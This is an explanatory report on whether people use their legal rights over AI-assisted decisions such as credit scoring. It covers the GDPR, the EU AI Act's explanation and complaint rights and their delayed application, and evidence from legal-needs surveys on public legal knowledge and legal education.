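# Do people use their rights over AI decisions, and does public legal education make a difference?

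## What does a person need in order to use a right over an AI decision?

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Laws on data protection, consumer credit and AI give the people affected some rights to be told that AI played a part, get an explanation, challenge the decision and complain to an authority. Most of these rights have no effect unless someone knows about them and acts. For about fifty years, researchers have studied whether ordinary people know about and use older rights, such as those of tenants, employees and shoppers. Their work provides most of the available evidence on whether the people who need rights over AI decisions will benefit from them, and whether teaching the public about law would help.

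### A refused loan

In an invented case, Nadia, who lives in Lyon, applies on a bank's website for a €6,000 loan to replace her car. The bank uses an AI system bought from an outside company to turn her data into a credit score. Her score falls below the bank's threshold, and ten minutes later the bank emails her a refusal. Nadia cannot see that the file behind the score leaves out the income from her second job. With that income, she would have got the loan.

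In AI law, Nadia is the affected person, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of AI. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the company that built the system is the provider.

Lawyers and researchers also write about "users", but the word can mean different people. In Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the EU AI Act, the duty to "inform users" concerns people who deal with an AI system directly, for instance by typing to a chatbot. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's briefing, uses the phrase "users (deployers)", so the user is the bank. In everyday speech, "user" can also include Nadia. A duty to tell people that they are chatting with a machine doesn't help her, because she has never touched the scoring system and may not know that it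 exists.

### Four kinds of right

| Kind | Who has to start | What it means for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The bank, unprompted | The bank tells her that it used automated processing and that she can object |
| Explanation | Nadia, by asking | The bank gives an account of how it reached this decision and what part AI played |
| Contestation | Nadia, by asking | She puts her side, and a person at the bank reviews the refusal |
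| Complaint | Nadia, or someone acting for her | A regulator looks into what the bank did |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, requires a lender that rejects an application to tell the applicant without delay. If the lender used automated processing, it must also tell her so, and inform her of her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. She gets an explanation, a chance to give her own view and a review only if she asks. French borrowers have been able to ask since 20 November 2026, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026), an article for consumers. Spain had still not put the new guarantees into force that October, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026), so a borrower refused credit in Madrid could be worse off than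 one in France.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, uses a loan case much like Nadia's to distinguish explanation from contestation, which people often treat as the same thing. A lender tells an applicant that she has too little credit history and too much debt for her income. She now knows why the lender refused her, but she can't check whether it had her data right or whether a different figure would have changed the result. An explanation gives the reason for a decision, but to contest the decision a person needs to find out whether it was correct. Nadia may well believe the bank if it tells her only that her income was too low, but if it shows her the income figure it used, she can spot the missing job.

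### Literacy, capability and education

Nadia's refusal is what researchers call a justiciable problem, one that raises legal issues whether or not the person sees it as legal. To do anything about it, she needs some legal literacy, which means knowing enough about law to recognise a legal problem and find out what to do about it. Wintersteiger (2015) recounts in *Legal Needs, Legal Capability and the Role of Public Legal Education* that the term once referred to lawyers' own competence and later widened to the competence anyone needs for a "meaningful and active life" in a society full of law.

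Legal capability is broader, covering the knowledge, skills, confidence and real opportunity a person needs to deal with a legal problem. Pleasence and Balmer, in *Legal capability and access to civil justice*, connect it to the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well people's lives are going by what they are really free to do. Nussbaum distinguishes a person's own abilities from the opportunities around them. Nadia might know the rules and write an excellent letter, but more teaching would not help her if the bank publishes no address to send it to.

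Sen also distinguishes between being able to achieve something and achieving it. This matters for the number people most often want to know, the use rate, which is the share of people entitled to use a right in a given situation who do use it. A use rate counts only achievements. Suppose Nadia reads the bank's notice, understands it, decides she can't be bothered to use her right, and borrows the money from her sister. She counts as a non-user even though she was fully capable of using it.

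Public legal education is teaching or information that helps the general public to know and use the law. A British task force, quoted by Wintersteiger, said it should provide confidence and skills, among other things. The Canadian justice department's definition excludes legal advice and representation for individuals. Wintersteiger also distinguishes information, which states the rules, from education, which gives people practice in applying the rules to their own circumstances.

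Help could reach Nadia at different moments. Years before the refusal, a school or an evening class might have taught her how lenders score people. On the day of the refusal, she might find a web page on refused loans or read the bank's notice. The notice carries similar information, but it comes from a transparency duty (a legal duty to tell people something about an AI system or a decision) and not from an educator. Or an adviser at a consumer association might read her email and draft the request for review with her. This is individual assistance, which falls outside public legal education. The distinction matters because a study in which advisers got more people to claim would be weak evidence of what a class or a leaflet can do.

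### Naming, blaming, claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, asked what happens before anyone reaches a lawyer or a court. They described three changes, all of which can happen, or fail to happen, largely in a person's mind.

*Naming* is saying to oneself that an experience has caused injury. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a ground for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. *Blaming* turns the injury into a grievance, when the worker holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible and believes that something might be done. *Claiming* is telling the responsible party and asking for a remedy. There is a dispute if that party refuses all or part of the claim, and a delay that the claimant interprets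 as resistance counts as a refusal.

The authors argued that most potential disputes end early, when people do not see an injury, do not hold anyone responsible, or complain only to friends. Cheaper courts and free lawyers help people who have already got as far as a dispute. If poorer and less educated people mostly drop out before then, the authors suspected, such reforms could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The article is a framework with scattered evidence behind it, so it cannot settle how large the early losses are. But the concern also applies to AI decisions. For example, a bank could run a very good review desk that serves only the sort of customer who always complains.

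The number of stages isn't fixed. Sarat himself later counted four in *Emergence of Disputes* (1984). Five are convenient for the loan case: Nadia has to learn that AI was used, see that something may be wrong, know that a right exists, decide to act, and complete the process.

### The five steps in the loan case

**Learning that AI was used** has no real counterpart in the older lists. Pleasence and Balmer quote one from 1976, by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, which goes from perceiving a grievance, to knowing the remedies and being ready to use them, to managing the claim. It assumes that people know roughly how the other side reached its decision. Nadia notices the refusal, as the shipyard worker noticed the trouble with his lungs, but she won't know about the scoring unless the bank mentions it. Failures at this step also leave little evidence. Among 168 legal cases about algorithmic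 decisions, Stewart classed not knowing the reason as the main obstacle in only 7%, and lack of access to evidence in about three quarters. As Stewart points out, people who never find out why they lost may never go to court, so the 7% is a poor measure of how common the problem is.

**Seeing that something may be wrong** is hard. Grozdanovski (2025), in *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act*, asks whether victims of algorithmic discrimination can know that they are victims, since the correlations behind an output often show no visible bias. The problem is older than AI. A 2006 task force of the US employment discrimination agency, cited by the labour law blog OnLabor, noted that rejected job applicants often don't realise that the employer may have used unlawful criteria. Felstiner and colleagues drew on psychological research to argue that people who blame themselves are less likely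 to see an injury or to complain about it. Refused borrowers can easily blame themselves; Nadia, for example, will probably conclude that she earns too little.

Even people who suspect an algorithm of discrimination may react less strongly than they would to a human. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of how people assign blame for algorithmic harm, raises this possibility. But its participants put a lot of blame on the developers and on those who used the system, so a borrower who knows that a bank used the score has someone to complain to.

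**Knowing that a right exists** is the step that public legal education affects most directly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) says that people must know they can contest a decision, and how, before they can do so. It calls for notice in plain language and support for those affected. Wrong information can do as much damage as none. AlgorithmWatch's *Fighting in the Dark* reports that Soizic Pénicaud, a digital rights researcher who trained people working with French welfare claimants, met a case worker whose one answer to claimants struggling with the software that processes their requests was "there's nothing you can do, it's the algorithm's fault". Claimants who believed her would have had no reason to look any further.

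**Deciding to act** depends on effort, confidence and past experience. Nadia has to weigh an evening's work and some embarrassment against a chance at €6,000. Pleasence and Balmer cite a study by the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur of people on low and moderate incomes in a Midwestern American city. Repeated failure to solve problems had left them in "frustrated resignation", and they did less about the next problem, as did others in their community. Some of them may have known their rights. Publicity can encourage people to act. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme on which a woman told how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a traffic stop. Hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories, but nobody counted how many went on to make a legal claim.

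**Completing the process** means finding the right office, meeting the deadline, producing payslips and getting an answer that changes something. Stewart lists ways a challenge can fail even after the person has an explanation: they can't get evidence to test the explanation, no forum exists to hear the challenge, the forum has no standards for deciding, or they win and nobody corrects the record.

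A real borrower in Finland went through all these steps, though in a different order. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how in July 2015 the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was buying building materials online. When he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to justify its decision, then pointed to a statistical score from an outside service. He had no payment defaults on record, and nobody had looked at his income. The score used his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, and he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

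He could hardly have discovered that alone. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official, investigated for more than a year and took the case to a tribunal, which banned the practice in spring 2018 under threat of a €100,000 fine. Finland's data protection regulator separately ordered the same lender to tell a complainant how its automated decision worked, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

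The man asked for reasons before he had any proof of a wrong. This is awkward for both the five steps and the law, because Nadia may need an explanation to see that something is wrong, but she gets one only if she already knows that she can ask. Pleasence and Balmer warn that people do not always go through the stages of a dispute in order, and here the law is one reason they don't.

### What an unused right can mean

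If very few people in Nadia's position ask for a review, one possible reason is that they don't know they have the right to one. But the bank may never have sent a proper notice, asking may have taken more effort than the loan was worth, or people may have expected the bank to confirm its own decision without reconsidering it. Some won't have wanted to object, because they thought the refusal was fair or had found the money elsewhere. So the question for legal education is how much of this non-use would remain if everybody knew the law.

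A made-up example shows why the other steps matter even to someone who cares only about education. Suppose 1,000 people receive refusals like Nadia's, and 60% of those who reach each of the five steps get past it. About 78 people then complete a challenge (1,000 times 0.6 to the fifth power). A campaign that raises knowledge of the right from 60% to 90% lifts this to about 117. Now suppose that banks send no notice and only 5% of applicants find out that AI was used. The same campaign raises the average number of completed challenges from about 6.5 to 9.7. The number rises by half in both cases, but the campaign helps about 39 more people in the first and about three in the second. Real steps are not independent like this (someone who has heard of the right to review will probably read the bank's email more carefully), so the calculation is only a rough guide to where losses would matter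 most.

The real percentages are difficult to measure, for a reason Felstiner and colleagues described in 1981. A researcher studying why some sick workers don't know they are sick has to tell them apart from healthy workers, and asking about symptoms may change what the workers notice. Felstiner and colleagues thought loans might be easier to study, because a researcher could read the loan documents to find house buyers harmed by unfair contracts. In Nadia's case, the equivalent document is the bank's file with the missing income, and neither she nor a survey researcher has a copy.

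## Which rights does the law give, and does it provide for teaching people about them?

Two EU laws provide most of the general rights over AI decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations do with personal data, with or without AI. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems, mostly in the way product safety law regulates products. Nearly all its duties fall on providers and deployers, and it gives affected people very few rights they can invoke themselves.

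Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by the Austrian ministry in charge of consumer protection, trace how a right to explanation got into the EU's AI Act. Neither the European Commission's draft nor the member states' version included one, and the European Parliament added it late in the process. Wendehorst and Dorffner consider it the Act's only individual right for affected persons in the strict sense.

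### What the GDPR gives

Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to inform people without being asked. Article 13 applies when it collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for example from a credit bureau. If it makes purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it must disclose this and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Nadia, the refused borrower in Lyon, needs no prior knowledge to receive this. But under Article 13 she receives it while filling in the application, before there is any decision to object to, and usually in a long privacy policy. The policy describes how the bank scores applicants in general, so she can't learn from it that her own file leaves out her second job.

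Organisations need not tell people what they already know. Under Article 14, they also need not inform people if doing so would take disproportionate effort, or if a law expressly provides for the organisation to obtain the data.

Under Article 15, the person has to ask for their data. Anyone can ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy, normally free and within a month. Nadia needs to know that she can ask and whom to ask, but she doesn't need to know that the bank used AI. The copy could help her more than any explanation of the algorithm, because it would show one salary where there should be two. If the decision was purely automated, she can also ask about the logic behind it, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on how specific the answer must be. The organisation may withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other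 people's data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests that misuse the right.

Article 22 generally bars organisations from subjecting people to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The legislators' own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human involved, give her view and contest the decision. So the bank needs a legal ground before it scores Nadia, whether or not she knows about it, but a human reviews the decision only if she asks.

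The word "solely" greatly narrows Article 22, which doesn't apply if a human takes a real part in the decision. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that this human must have the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal, so a clerk who can only click "confirm" doesn't count. But Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that, on a widely held view, Article 22 didn't apply as long as an organisation's procedure ensured that someone checked each case, even if that person nearly always went along with the machine, a tendency known as automation bias.

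### The SCHUFA judgment

Another way around Article 22 was for one company to calculate a score and another to make the decision. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase wrong entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions.

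The Court of Justice rejected this on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, OQ could ask only the lender about the logic, and the lender usually doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. Since the judgment, she can ask the bureau about the logic.

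The ruling changes little for Nadia because her bank runs the scoring system itself and refuses everyone below a threshold, which was already an automated decision on any reading of the law. It matters more to people whose lender buys the score from another company, and perhaps, by the same logic, to job applicants whose employer buys a ranking from a testing company. But a loan applicant cannot see how much the lender's employee relied on the score. She has to take the lender's word for it, or go to an authority or a court that can look at the lender's records.

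### Notices under the AI Act

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, a deployer that uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help humans make them, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The deployer must do this without being asked, so people don't need to know about the rule beforehand.

Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring and the management of workers, school admissions and marking, eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls, as well as uses in policing, migration and the courts. It doesn't list motor insurance, or tenant screening as such, and its entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Under Article 6(3), a provider can also take a system out of the high-risk class if the system performs only a minor task,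 such as preparing files for a human assessor, but not if it profiles people, as credit scoring does. A separate directive governs what people must be told about police uses.

The law requires little in the notice. The legislators wrote in recital 93 that deployers should also tell people about their right to an explanation, but they did not put this in Article 26(11). Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, and they are not binding by themselves, so a bank could arguably comply with a one-sentence notice that it uses a high-risk AI system. Nadia would then learn that AI was used, which is the first of the five steps towards using a right, but not that she has a right to an explanation.

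Article 50 is the provision that most people will come across. It applies whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* sets out its four parts:

- Providers must design systems that talk to people so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
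- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way.
- Deployers of systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric features must inform the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

Here too, the company has to act first, and there are exceptions for some uses in criminal investigations. None of the four duties covers the score behind the decision to refuse Nadia.

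### Explanation and complaint under the AI Act

Article 86 goes further, but only for people who ask. Under the English text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer takes the decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

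Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 of the AI Act is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. They concede that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right, but argue that the legislators can't have meant to pass a provision that adds nothing. So in their view Article 86 covers any use of a system that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the result. For example, a recruiter might see an AI ranking of fifty applicants, read the top fifteen applications properly and reject the rest after a glance. The employer can say that Article 22 doesn't apply because a human decided, but on this reading a rejected applicant could still use Article 86 to ask what the ranking did.

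The right has considerable exclusions. It doesn't cover safety systems in critical infrastructure, EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. It may add little for Nadia, whose case the GDPR and the consumer credit directive already cover. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis arguing that this overlap with the GDPR may limit the new right's practical effect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, is more hopeful. BEUC had campaigned for the right and wants explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

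Most commentators hold that people affected by a system that Article 6(3) takes out of the high-risk class have no right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree if the provider took the system out of the class. But they would not let a deployer avoid giving an explanation by claiming that it had used a high-risk system only for something minor, since any deployer could make that claim.

To use Article 86, Nadia must also know, or at least suspect, that a high-risk system was involved and that the right exists. The paper calls the first requirement a practical gap in protection, because someone who merely suspects AI has no proof. It proposes that the organisation should have to give some account of how it decided whenever there are objective signs of AI use, such as most firms in its sector using AI. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, and a borrower would have to persuade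 a court to accept it.

If an Austrian public authority made the decision and the person affected had to sue separately for an explanation, the deadline for appealing against the decision would be long past by the time she won. Wendehorst and Dorffner recommend that Austria legislate for a complaint procedure like the one under the GDPR. The AI Act's list of fines covers breaches of Articles 26 and 50 but not of Article 86, so it is up to member states to penalise a deployer that refuses to explain.

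According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the AI Act may complain to the authority that supervises AI products, even if they aren't affected themselves. The authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. Parliament had wanted the authority to report progress and results to complainants, who could go to court if it did nothing, but Article 85 includes neither provision. Wendehorst and Dorffner therefore treat it as a right to report something, and doubt that it should be called a remedy. A data protection authority, by contrast, must investigate a GDPR complaint to the extent appropriate and tell the complainant the outcome, so it is the better place for Nadia's complaint.

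### Does the right to explanation apply yet?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including the notice under Article 26(11), from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The legislators justified these delays by saying that technical standards were late and national authorities had been set up late. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 as planned, but providers whose generative systems were already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to mark their output.

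The Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where Article 113 sets another date, and the postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86*, a page with the amended text, shows the right in Chapter IX, Section 4, with the other remedies. So Articles 85 and 86 have both applied since 2 August 2026.

It is unclear whether anyone can get an explanation under Article 86 today, because there seem to be reasonable arguments on both sides. The right covers only decisions based on a *high-risk* system, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in Section 1 of Chapter III and does not apply until December 2027. A bank could therefore tell Nadia that, legally, it has no high-risk system yet. She could reply that the delay doesn't cover Annex III itself, which lists credit scoring, and that the stated reason for the delay was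 missing technical standards, which a bank doesn't need in order to explain a refusal.

The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. For high-risk systems on the market before December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every system in use now, in December 2026, is already on the market. Read literally, Article 86 therefore covers no decision that a bank or employer is making today.

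A court might read Article 111(2) more narrowly. In recital 39, the European Union's legislators describe this grace period as a way to sell more units of the same model without new requirements or certification, which suggests that they had product rules in mind rather than people's rights. But if courts read the article literally, a bank that keeps an old scoring system without significant changes would owe its customers neither the notice nor the explanation, even after the postponement ends on 2 December 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period does end, on 2 August 2030.

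Commentators give different impressions of when the right to explanation applies, mostly without discussing the problem. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial website about the Act, gives 2 August 2026, based on the original Article 113. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the general date has not changed and lists the Annex III requirements under December 2027, but it has no entry for the right to explanation. The law firm Cooley leaves Article 86 off its list of obligations that kept their date, and Reed Smith does not mention it either. The most defensible answer is that the right is formally in force, but that until December 2027 a deployer has good grounds for refusing almost any request.

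Job applicants rejected by a recruiter who used an AI ranking lose the most from this. Because a human took part, the employer can deny that it made an automated decision under the GDPR. The AI Act was supposed to give these applicants a notice and an explanation, but for now they cannot count on either. They can still ask for a copy of their data.

### Four places outside the EU

Delays and repeals have been common elsewhere too. The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. California's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making in 2025, and Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, alongside an older right in its data protection law. (New York City has a narrower law, for hiring tools only.)

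| Place | What an affected person can get | Main limits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Information about a significant automated decision, and a chance to respond, get a human involved and contest it | No meaningful human involvement in the decision | In force since 5 February 2026; lenders and employers no longer need one of the three old grounds for most such decisions |
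| California | Notice before use, an opt-out with exceptions, and an explanation on request | The technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Notice, an account of an unfavourable decision, correction of wrong data, and human review | The system must materially influence an important decision | The state repealed the 2024 law before it took effect; a narrower one applies from 1 January 2027 |
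| South Korea | Notice to users of high-impact AI, and an explanation for affected persons as far as is technically and reasonably possible; for fully automated decisions, a right to refuse or ask for an explanation | Users are not always the people affected | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year; the older data protection right has applied since March 2024 |

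Nadia would be reasonably well protected in London, where the bank must tell her about the decision and give her a way to contest it. In Los Angeles, the new regulations might not help her at all, because California's privacy law exempts data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law.

A public campaign that starts before a law takes effect risks teaching people rules that later change. Colorado's legislature moved the start of its 2024 law from February to June 2026, then replaced it. Anyone who taught Coloradans in 2025 to use their new rights to explanation and appeal would have been teaching a law that never applied.

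### Who has to teach the public?

Article 4 of the AI Act, headed "AI literacy", covers the staff of AI providers and deployers and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, not the public. It originally obliged providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among these people. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among them, and are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level. The European Union's legislators gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

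The official text keeps a weaker duty on companies and adds a duty for public bodies to support them, although Cooley describes the change as a shift of the duty to the Commission and the member states. The Commission and member states must help providers and deployers to comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

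Both versions mention affected persons only as people a company must consider when it trains its staff to use the systems on them. Nadia's bank therefore has to think about her when it designs a course for its loan officers, but nobody has to offer her a course. She could still benefit indirectly from the staff training. For example, a better-trained case worker might not have told French welfare claimants that nothing could be done about the algorithm.

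The Act's definition of AI literacy is much broader than the duty. Under Article 3(56), which the 2026 amendment did not change, it means the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers *and affected persons* to make informed use of AI and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms, taking into account their respective rights and obligations. In recital 20, the legislators add that affected persons should have the knowledge to understand how AI-assisted decisions will affect them. This is close to legal literacy, but the definition imposes no obligation by itself, and Article 4 uses the term only for staff.

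The Act comes closest to a duty towards the public in Article 66, which lists the Board's tasks. One is to support the Commission in promoting public awareness and understanding of the benefits, risks, safeguards, rights and obligations connected with AI. Although this covers rights, the Board only has to support the Commission's work, with no budget or measure of success, and it would be hard to say what would count as a breach.

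The recommendations under the new Article 4 could have more practical effect, since the Board must take European competence frameworks into account. Recital 8 mentions two that member states might use, the Digital Competence Framework for Citizens and the AI Literacy Framework for Primary and Secondary Education. The 2025 draft of the schools framework grouped its competences under engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI. These mostly suit pupils who will use AI themselves. A pupil could do well at all four and still not know, as an adult, that she can ask a bank for a human review of an automated decision.

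The GDPR contains an older and clearer duty. Article 57(1)(b) requires every data protection authority to promote public awareness and understanding of the "risks, rules, safeguards and rights" in relation to processing personal data, with specific attention to activities for children. Article 57(1)(e) requires it to tell anyone who asks how to exercise their rights under the GDPR. The duty covers Articles 15 and 22, which provide most of what Nadia can use. It doesn't cover Article 86 or the notice under Article 26(11), because those belong to the AI Act. Each authority decides how much awareness is enough, and awareness work competes with investigations for staff.

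The 2023 consumer credit directive, which gives Nadia her human assessment, also requires member states to promote consumer education on responsible borrowing and debt management. AI lawyers rarely mention this provision. A government could easily include the right to a human assessment in that education, but the directive doesn't require it to, and a course on managing debt may well not cover what borrowers can do after a bank refuses them.

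The duty with the widest audience is in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 20, each party must encourage and promote adequate digital literacy and digital skills "for all segments of the population". The duty binds only states that ratify the convention. It also refers to literacy and skills rather than rights, so a state could claim to have complied by teaching people to use a chatbot without teaching them their rights.

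### An Austrian programme on the right itself

Austria has gone further than any of these provisions requires. Its consumer protection ministry commissioned a project on the right in Article 86, called *Aufklärung 4.0* ("Enlightenment 4.0"), which was run by the Research Institute, a digital human rights centre in Vienna. According to the institute's slides, the project was needed because the article contains no concrete instructions for people who have to apply it. In *Aufklärung 4.0*, Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) worked out the legal theory. A second publication, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), is a manual for consumers.

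This manual is public legal education about a right over AI decisions, not a course in how to use AI. In Wintersteiger's terms it is closer to information than to education, since a manual can explain a rule but can't provide supervised practice in applying it. It came out more than a year before the right was due to apply, so that advisers at consumer organisations had time to prepare.

The Sozialministerium's manual was written early and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the right applies. That was correct at the time, and on the wording of Article 113 it still is. But a reader who sent her bank a request this autumn could have received a reply citing Article 6, Article 111 and December 2027, and she would have needed a lawyer to dispute it.

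## Do people know their legal rights and recognise a legal problem?

Nadia will ask for a human review only if she knows she can, or at least suspects that the law has something to do with refused loans. Researchers have measured both kinds of knowledge for older rights, such as a tenant's right to repairs, by interviewing the public. The results depend a good deal on how the researchers ask their questions.

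### How legal-needs surveys work

Court records and lawyers' files cover only people who reached a court or a lawyer. To find out about everyone else, the legal scholar Hazel Genn surveyed the public in England and Wales between 1996 and 1998. Her *Paths to Justice* (1999) introduced the term "justiciable problem" and became the prototype for national surveys around the world, according to REF's *Reshaping policy and practice on citizens’ access to justice in the UK*, a case study from the British assessment of university research. The Nuffield Foundation, the charity that funded Genn's work, counts at least 26 large national surveys in at least 15 jurisdictions since the mid-1990s, 24 of which follow her survey's structure.

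In a legal needs survey, the interviewer usually goes through a list of situations, such as an unfair dismissal or a dispute over money in a divorce, and asks the respondent which of them have happened to her in the past few years, what she did, who helped her and how it ended. About half of the surveys list 70 or more problems, according to the *Framework for Conducting Legal Needs Surveys*, a guide from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. By contrast, interviewers in India in 2017 simply asked people whether they'd had a dispute in the past five years.

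Good interviewers avoid the word "legal" when they ask people about legal problems, because people tend to associate law with crime and leave out problems such as a landlord not fixing the boiler. In an experiment that the OECD describes, researchers introduced the same survey to some people as being about "different kinds of legal problems or disputes" and to others without the word "legal". In the first group, 50.8% reported a problem, compared with 62.6% in the second.

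More than half of the surveys ask only about problems that were "difficult to solve", to keep out trivial ones. This wording has an even larger effect and can reduce reporting by around 30%. The OECD advises against it, because a problem may have been easy for someone because she knew the law. Response rates also vary widely. Nuffield Foundation's *Technical Details of Recent Legal Needs Surveys* gives 60% for an Australian survey in 2008 and 21% for a Canadian one in the same year. The British charity Legal Action Group objects in *Paths to justice* that samples of the general population will hardly include people who sleep on the street or some groups of immigrants.

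The OECD's standard list of problems includes an inaccurate credit rating, but Nadia hasn't seen the bank's file, so she would probably tell the interviewer that she'd had no such problem.

### Fifteen questions in Victoria

One of the most thorough of these surveys is the Public Understanding of Law Survey in the Australian state of Victoria. Interviewers spoke to 6,008 people, mostly face to face, and 42% of them reported at least one justiciable problem, according to the Victoria Law Foundation's *Everyday problems and legal need*. *The Public Understanding of Law Survey (PULS) Annotated Questionnaire* (Balmer, Pleasence and colleagues, 2022) explains that the survey used a random sample of adults and that interviews took 40 minutes on average. Interviewers asked most questions about law and lawyers after people had reported their problems, so that the word "law" wouldn't put them off.

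Near the start of the interview, interviewers asked 15 yes/no questions, three each on renting, neighbours, shopping, work and family. They asked, for example, whether a landlord can enter a renter's home for routine repairs without telling her first, and whether an employer can consider people's ages when deciding whom to make redundant. Respondents could answer yes or no, either "definitely" or "probably", or say they didn't know, and the interviewer assured them not knowing was common.

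Pleasence and Balmer report that, on average, people answered only 45% of the questions both confidently and correctly. The figure rises to just over 70% if tentative correct answers are included, and to 77% if "don't know" responses are also excluded.

But someone who knew no law at all and tossed a coin would get 50%. Suppose that every answer came either from knowledge or from a coin toss. Then a score of 77% means that people knew the answer to about 54% of the questions they answered, and guessed half of the remaining 46% correctly. They answered roughly nine questions in ten, so they knew a little under half of the whole test, which is close to the 45%. (The calculation assumes that people's mistakes are random. They aren't, so it is only a rough check.)

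Researchers present this result quite differently. In *The Public Understanding of Law Survey (PULS) Volume 2*, Balmer, Pleasence and colleagues (2024) report "relatively high levels of legal knowledge", but add that people are often ignorant of the law on everyday problems. Pleasence and Balmer use the same data as evidence of a substantial deficit. The lower figure seems more relevant for someone in Nadia's position, since a person who thinks she *probably* has a right may not insist on it when a bank says no, though that belief might be enough to make her look it up.

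### Recognising a legal problem

People usually don't describe their own problems as legal. *What makes a legal problem* (Balmer, Denvir and colleagues, 2026) reports that in surveys in England and Wales in 2010 and 2012, respondents put 47% of their justiciable problems (those that raise legal issues) down to bad luck and called 18% bureaucratic, but only 11% legal. In Victoria, the share called legal was 34%. The difference is hard to interpret because surveys vary in the problems they list and how they word the questions.

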